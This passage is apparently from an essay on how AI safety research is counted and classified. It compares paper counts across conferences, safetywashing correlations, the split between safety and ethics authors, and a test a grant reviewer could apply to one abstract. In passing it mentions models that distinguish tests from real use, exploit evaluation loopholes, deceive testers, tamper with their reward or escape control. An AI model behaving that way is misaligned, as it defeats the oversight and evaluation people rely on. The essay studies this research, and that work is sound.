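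Labels probably matter too, because Silva and Oduro had separate categories for audits and for general tests of harmful or untrustworthy output, which together held 104 papers. The other count had neither category, so its classifier may have put some of these tests under dangerous capabilities, which account for 44 of the 73 extra papers. The two counts also covered different venues, since Silva and Oduro included conferences on language processing and ethics, as well as a fourth machine-learning conference.

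The 1.3% is also a strict figure, because it leaves out three subjects that are mainly about very capable systems: scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems that know more than they do), agent foundations, and research on "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour). Adding them raises the share to 8.3% in *Whose Safety?* and 12.8% in the three-conference count. The wider count would still exclude a paper on jailbreaks that extract recipes for nerve agents, because its main subject is red-teaming. It would also exclude research on control that appears only in a company report or preprint.

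The mix of subjects has changed as the field has grown. In 2020, 56% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* tried to understand models, and 18% tried to attack them, constrain them or test them for threats. By 2025 the shares were 33% and 60%. Agent foundations fell from 18% to 0.6%, although the number of papers on it rose from about six, out of only 34 safety papers in 2020, to about eight. Its share fell because many more people joined the field to work on chatbots.

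### Who the papers say is at risk

Of the 4,226 ethics papers in the same collection, by contrast, 42% address fairness and discrimination, and 23% address privacy and surveillance. The largest single subject is privacy, with 949 papers, followed by allocative fairness, with 883. Allocative fairness concerns how systems distribute things like loans and jobs, so it would include the hypothetical lending project. Another 690 papers study stereotypes and other social bias in model outputs.

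Even this group has few papers on some harms that are prominent in public debate. It includes 27 papers on surveillance and policing, 33 on the environment and wider effects on society, and 58 on the working conditions of people who label data or do similar jobs. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, which suits mathematical methods.

Silva and Oduro also recorded whether each abstract mentions any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. Only 11% of safety papers do, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The safety figure was about the same in 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. It varies a lot by subject:

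| Subject of safety paper | Share mentioning harm to people |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2% |
| Scalable oversight | 5% |
| Adversarial robustness | 7% |
| Safeguards | 8% |
| Alignment training | 17% |
| Red-teaming | 22% |
| Tests of harm and trustworthiness | 26% |
| Audits | 46%, of only 13 papers |

The other 89% includes papers on catastrophe as well as papers that mention no danger of any kind. General references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk did not count as harm to people. Under a separate label, about 37% of safety abstracts, or roughly 800 papers, describe no harm at all. Another 54% describe a harm only in safety vocabulary, most often with words like "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", which refer to what a model does rather than to the consequences.

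So at least 37% of published safety papers name neither a catastrophe nor an affected group in the abstract. The true share is probably much higher, since an abstract can report a jailbreak without saying what anyone would do with it. Nobody has counted how many papers in the 54% mention catastrophe. Silva and Oduro's classifiers used only titles and abstracts, and the introductions may say more.

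One reason for the silence about catastrophe may be that few AI researchers worry about it most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which 3% of researchers said their greatest worry was advanced AI escaping control and threatening human existence, too few to put it among the ten leading concerns. But the 3% excludes a researcher who ranks loss of control just behind misinformation, though she might gladly apply for a grant to work on either.

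### University authors

Neither count shows what universities alone work on, because both include company papers and neither breaks down topics by the authors' employers. Strauss and colleagues separated university papers from company papers, but their safety category is too broad to show which kind of risk the university papers address.

In a rough check using the three-conference count, interpretability remains a large subject without papers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies have authors on at most 232 of the safety papers, about a tenth of the total, and many of those papers also have university co-authors. If we removed all 232, interpretability would make up between 20% and 31% of the rest, compared with 28% now.

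The three companies could have contributed to all 101 papers on the rare subjects (control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk) or to none of them, so it is unknown whether academics do much of the published work on them. The list of papers is public, and someone could find out in a day or two by checking who wrote each one.

### Methods that may help without naming a danger

Research can be useful for AI safety even if its abstract mentions no danger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain why interpretability might matter for very capable systems. Most safety tests examine a model's behavior, but a system that could deceive its testers might behave well only while they were watching. Researchers who could follow the model's internal computation would have a second source of evidence. The same skill could reveal whether a hiring system relies on an applicant's race, so one method may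 help address both advanced-AI risk and present harms.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments, provides recent evidence of this problem with testing. It found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and it warns that developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Methods that don't rely on behaviour are therefore more valuable than they looked a few years ago, even if their inventors didn't intend this use.

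In scalable oversight research, experiments on today's models can bear on later ones. In a design called "sandwiching", researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than its supervisor but less than an expert. For example, a supervisor with no medical training tries a method for getting correct medical answers from a language model, and doctors then grade the answers. If the method works, there is some reason to hope that it will also work where no human expert exists. An abstract could describe the experiment as a way to get better medical answers without mentioning advanced AI.

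This argument is weak because it can be used to justify almost anything. It restates the mid-term safety hypothesis and gives no estimate of how much method research will help. Juric and colleagues already had doubts about explanation methods in 2020. They pointed out that a method can produce a plausible but wrong explanation, and that there are no guarantees when a system is working against the people inspecting it, which is when a supervisor would most need the explanation to be true. They also thought that some advanced ideas might be too complicated to explain both accurately and in a way people could follow.

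A fair test would be to count how many methods from the interpretability papers of, say, 2021 have since been used by a developer to detect or prevent a harm. Without such a test, the 761 interpretability papers in *Whose Safety?* are best treated as potential contributions to safety.

### Research that mainly improves products

Much of the same research may simply make AI systems work better. The best evidence for this comes from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score well on safety tests just because they are more capable in general. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

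They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put every test on the same scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is that combination:

capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

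Here *B*ᵢ₁ is the model's standardised result on the first test and *w*₁ is that test's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agree. The measure is Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on a safety test. Two models differ by one place each, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9, and the safety test tells us little that we didn't know from the capability ranking. If the safety ranks were 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, ρ would be −0.3, and the test would be measuring something else.

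Ren and colleagues measured how strongly two common tests of how well models match human preferences correlate with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues regard anything below 0.4 as low. Both preference tests correlated about as strongly with the amount of computing used to train the models as with capability. A company could therefore do better on these "alignment" tests by training a bigger model, without any new safety research.

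This matters for the conference counts because 94% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* rely on automated measurements and about 1% study people. Alignment training is the third-largest subject among those papers. Some of its critics call it "business alignment" because developers often reduce human values to preferences about summaries, code and copy-editing. Its defenders answer that a system's capability is different from how well people can direct it, and that a capable system with the wrong goal would be worse than an incapable one. Ren and colleagues list arguments like these on both sides and call them all dubious. They would rather researchers publish each new safety test with its correlation to capability.

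But their results don't justify dismissing the whole subject. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people like a model's answers. Neither is a test for misuse such as making nerve agents, which greater capability can make worse. The correlation also compares different models, so it can't show what a particular method does. A training method that made a model less likely to lie to its supervisors, without changing its mathematical ability, would be progress on safety even if, across 26 models, the more capable ones also lie less. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may be different now.

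The older literature is also closely tied to products. Juric and colleagues found that applications in areas such as transport, medicine and robotics drove most of the growth in safety research up to 2019. Two subjects with longer-term aims, interruptibility (whether people can switch a system off) and reward hacking (when a system exploits a flaw in its stated objective), received less attention.

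Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a similar conclusion from a close reading of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large databases up to November 2023 for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. They dropped any paper that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, as well as papers too specific to one application. Then they sorted the rest by the kind of risk. From most papers to fewest, the order was:

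1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring, including systems that nobody can explain
3. badly specified systems
4. lack of control enforcement, including goals that conflict with human preferences
5. unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, including existential risk

The last group contains the papers that discuss malevolent or superintelligent AI directly. The fourth group also includes research on advanced AI, in its work on systems that tamper with their own reward or develop a goal of their own during training. Both behaviors are long-standing worries about very capable systems.

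Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see the work on noise and outliers as a continuation of safety engineering for aircraft and nuclear plants, where reliability is a large part of safety, rather than as product improvement labeled as safety. That view is reasonable for a driving system that fails in fog. It is harder to apply to a classifier that gains two percentage points on a standard set of noisy pictures, unless someone says where the classifier will be used and what happens when it is wrong.

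The review's search terms also made robustness likely to rank first, because "robust" was one of only three safety terms and neither "catastrophic" nor "existential" was included. The review left out most preprints and all forum posts, where a lot of the writing on advanced AI appears. It also ended just before the field grew rapidly. In the three-conference count, 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research was broad and mostly practical before then, but it is too old to describe the field in 2026.

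### Attention to documented harms

Another worry is that the word "safety" draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, which is that talent, money and attention go to unlikely future disasters while people who now suffer discrimination have to wait. They also describe a complaint from the other side, that ethics researchers ask for things like "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what an engineer should change.

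*Whose Safety?* reports that eight of the 2,182 papers it classifies as safety research mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because Silva and Oduro's rules put most work on social bias under ethics, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class. Only three describe the racial harm in safety terms. Several papers presented the harm as an ethics problem even when a safety measure caused it. They found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models safer, worked badly for speakers of African American English.

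The label has consequences outside universities. Silva and Oduro note that most AI companies' safety policies commit them to act on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not on discrimination. They mention Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. Such policies influence which tests researchers build. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. The report still covers jobs, manipulation and human autonomy, and they describe it as a complement to broader assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. This division of work is sensible if governments read both the report and the panel's assessment.

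The evidence that safety research has displaced ethics research is weaker. Across all ten conferences, ethics research kept its share of accepted papers while safety grew. But at the machine-learning and language conferences alone, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025, when safety reached 6.4%. Safety may therefore be drawing some attention away from ethics there, though the total amount of ethics work is still growing. Paper counts also do not show that money moved from one to the other. In the United States, the clearest recent threat to grants on fairness has come from government policy against diversity programmes, which is unrelated to interest in advanced AI.

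Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to study the separation between safety and ethics researchers. They linked co-authors among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in their collection. About 83% of the links joined authors in the same category, which Roytburg and Miller describe as evidence of a schism. But if the 1,233 authors in the network who publish only on safety and the 1,003 who publish only on ethics chose partners at random, about half of their links would still be within one category. People in any field also tend to write with others who study the same thing, and Roytburg and Miller don't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring subjects.

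Other results in their study point to a milder division. More than half of the authors in the network, 2,328 people, had worked with vocabulary from both sides. Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors they could connect through five or fewer co-authorship links:

| Pair | Connected within five links |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |
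| One of each, if labels were random | 21.5% |

Pairs of one ethics author and one safety author are less connected than chance would predict, so the separation between the two fields is real. But an ethics author is slightly easier to connect with a safety author than with another ethics author, which suggests that ethics research is itself scattered. With seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and the average of the two kinds of same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

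The network seems to depend on a few well-connected people, but most of this comes from how co-authorship works in general. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, and the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would answer the worry about distraction by broadening the term "AI safety" rather than dropping it. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh argues that treating safety as the prevention of extinction sidelines the engineers who are repairing today's systems and makes practical lawmakers suspicious of the whole subject. She would still consider unlikely catastrophes but put measurable risks first. A broader definition might attract more researchers, but it would also make spending on catastrophe prevention harder to measure, since that research would be a small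 part of a much larger total.

Silva and Oduro go further. They follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the safety movement's ideas back to eugenics, and they draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that when people in the field speak of protecting humanity, they have a white Western elite in mind. Many people in AI safety would reject that account, and the counts can't settle the matter because abstracts don't record where a field's ideas came from. Silva and Oduro said in advance which results would contradict their expectations, and none appeared. But their finding that safety papers almost never mention race doesn't establish their explanation, since an ordinary division of labour, in which specialists in ethics study racial harm and publish at ethics conferences, would produce much the same numbers.

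### A test for one abstract

A grant reviewer can judge a single proposal without settling these arguments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Their definition suggests that she should check the abstract for which system the research concerns, what harm it addresses, and how the result would lower the risk.

Deciding whether a project addresses advanced AI or present harms requires knowing which systems the researchers will study and which systems they expect their results to apply to. These often differ, as when a team experiments on a small model and hopes to learn about much larger ones. It also requires knowing who would be harmed and how. "Unsafe outputs" is too vague, while "a novice gets working instructions for a nerve agent" and "a bank refuses applicants who would have repaid" are specific enough.

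The hardest part is showing how the research would change what people do. The abstract should name who would act differently because of the result, such as a developer, a regulator or a hospital, and describe an experiment that could show the method doesn't work. If the researchers plan to measure success with a test score, a reviewer should also ask whether a larger model would get the same score without their method.

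Here is how four invented abstracts would fare:

| Abstract | System | Harm | Route | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find how a small model represents numbers | Small model; no wider claim | None named | None given | Basic research |
| Detect lies from a model's internal activity | Language models, including more capable ones | A system deceives its supervisors and escapes control | Developers monitor models in use; the method fails if it misses lies by models trained to deceive | Advanced-AI risk |
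| Correct a lending model | Systems that banks use now | Creditworthy people can't get loans | Banks adopt the correction; refusal rates show whether it worked | Present harms |
| Train a chatbot to give answers that users prefer | Chatbots in use | "Unsafe outputs" | A larger model might score just as well | Product improvement |

The project on numbers may still be worth funding, and it may matter more for safety than the other three. The reviewer could ask the applicants what it is for. If they reply that the same technique should reveal when a model is hiding what it knows, and add an experiment to check this on a larger model, she can reclassify the project as work on advanced-AI risk. Adding only a sentence about loss of control should not change its classification.
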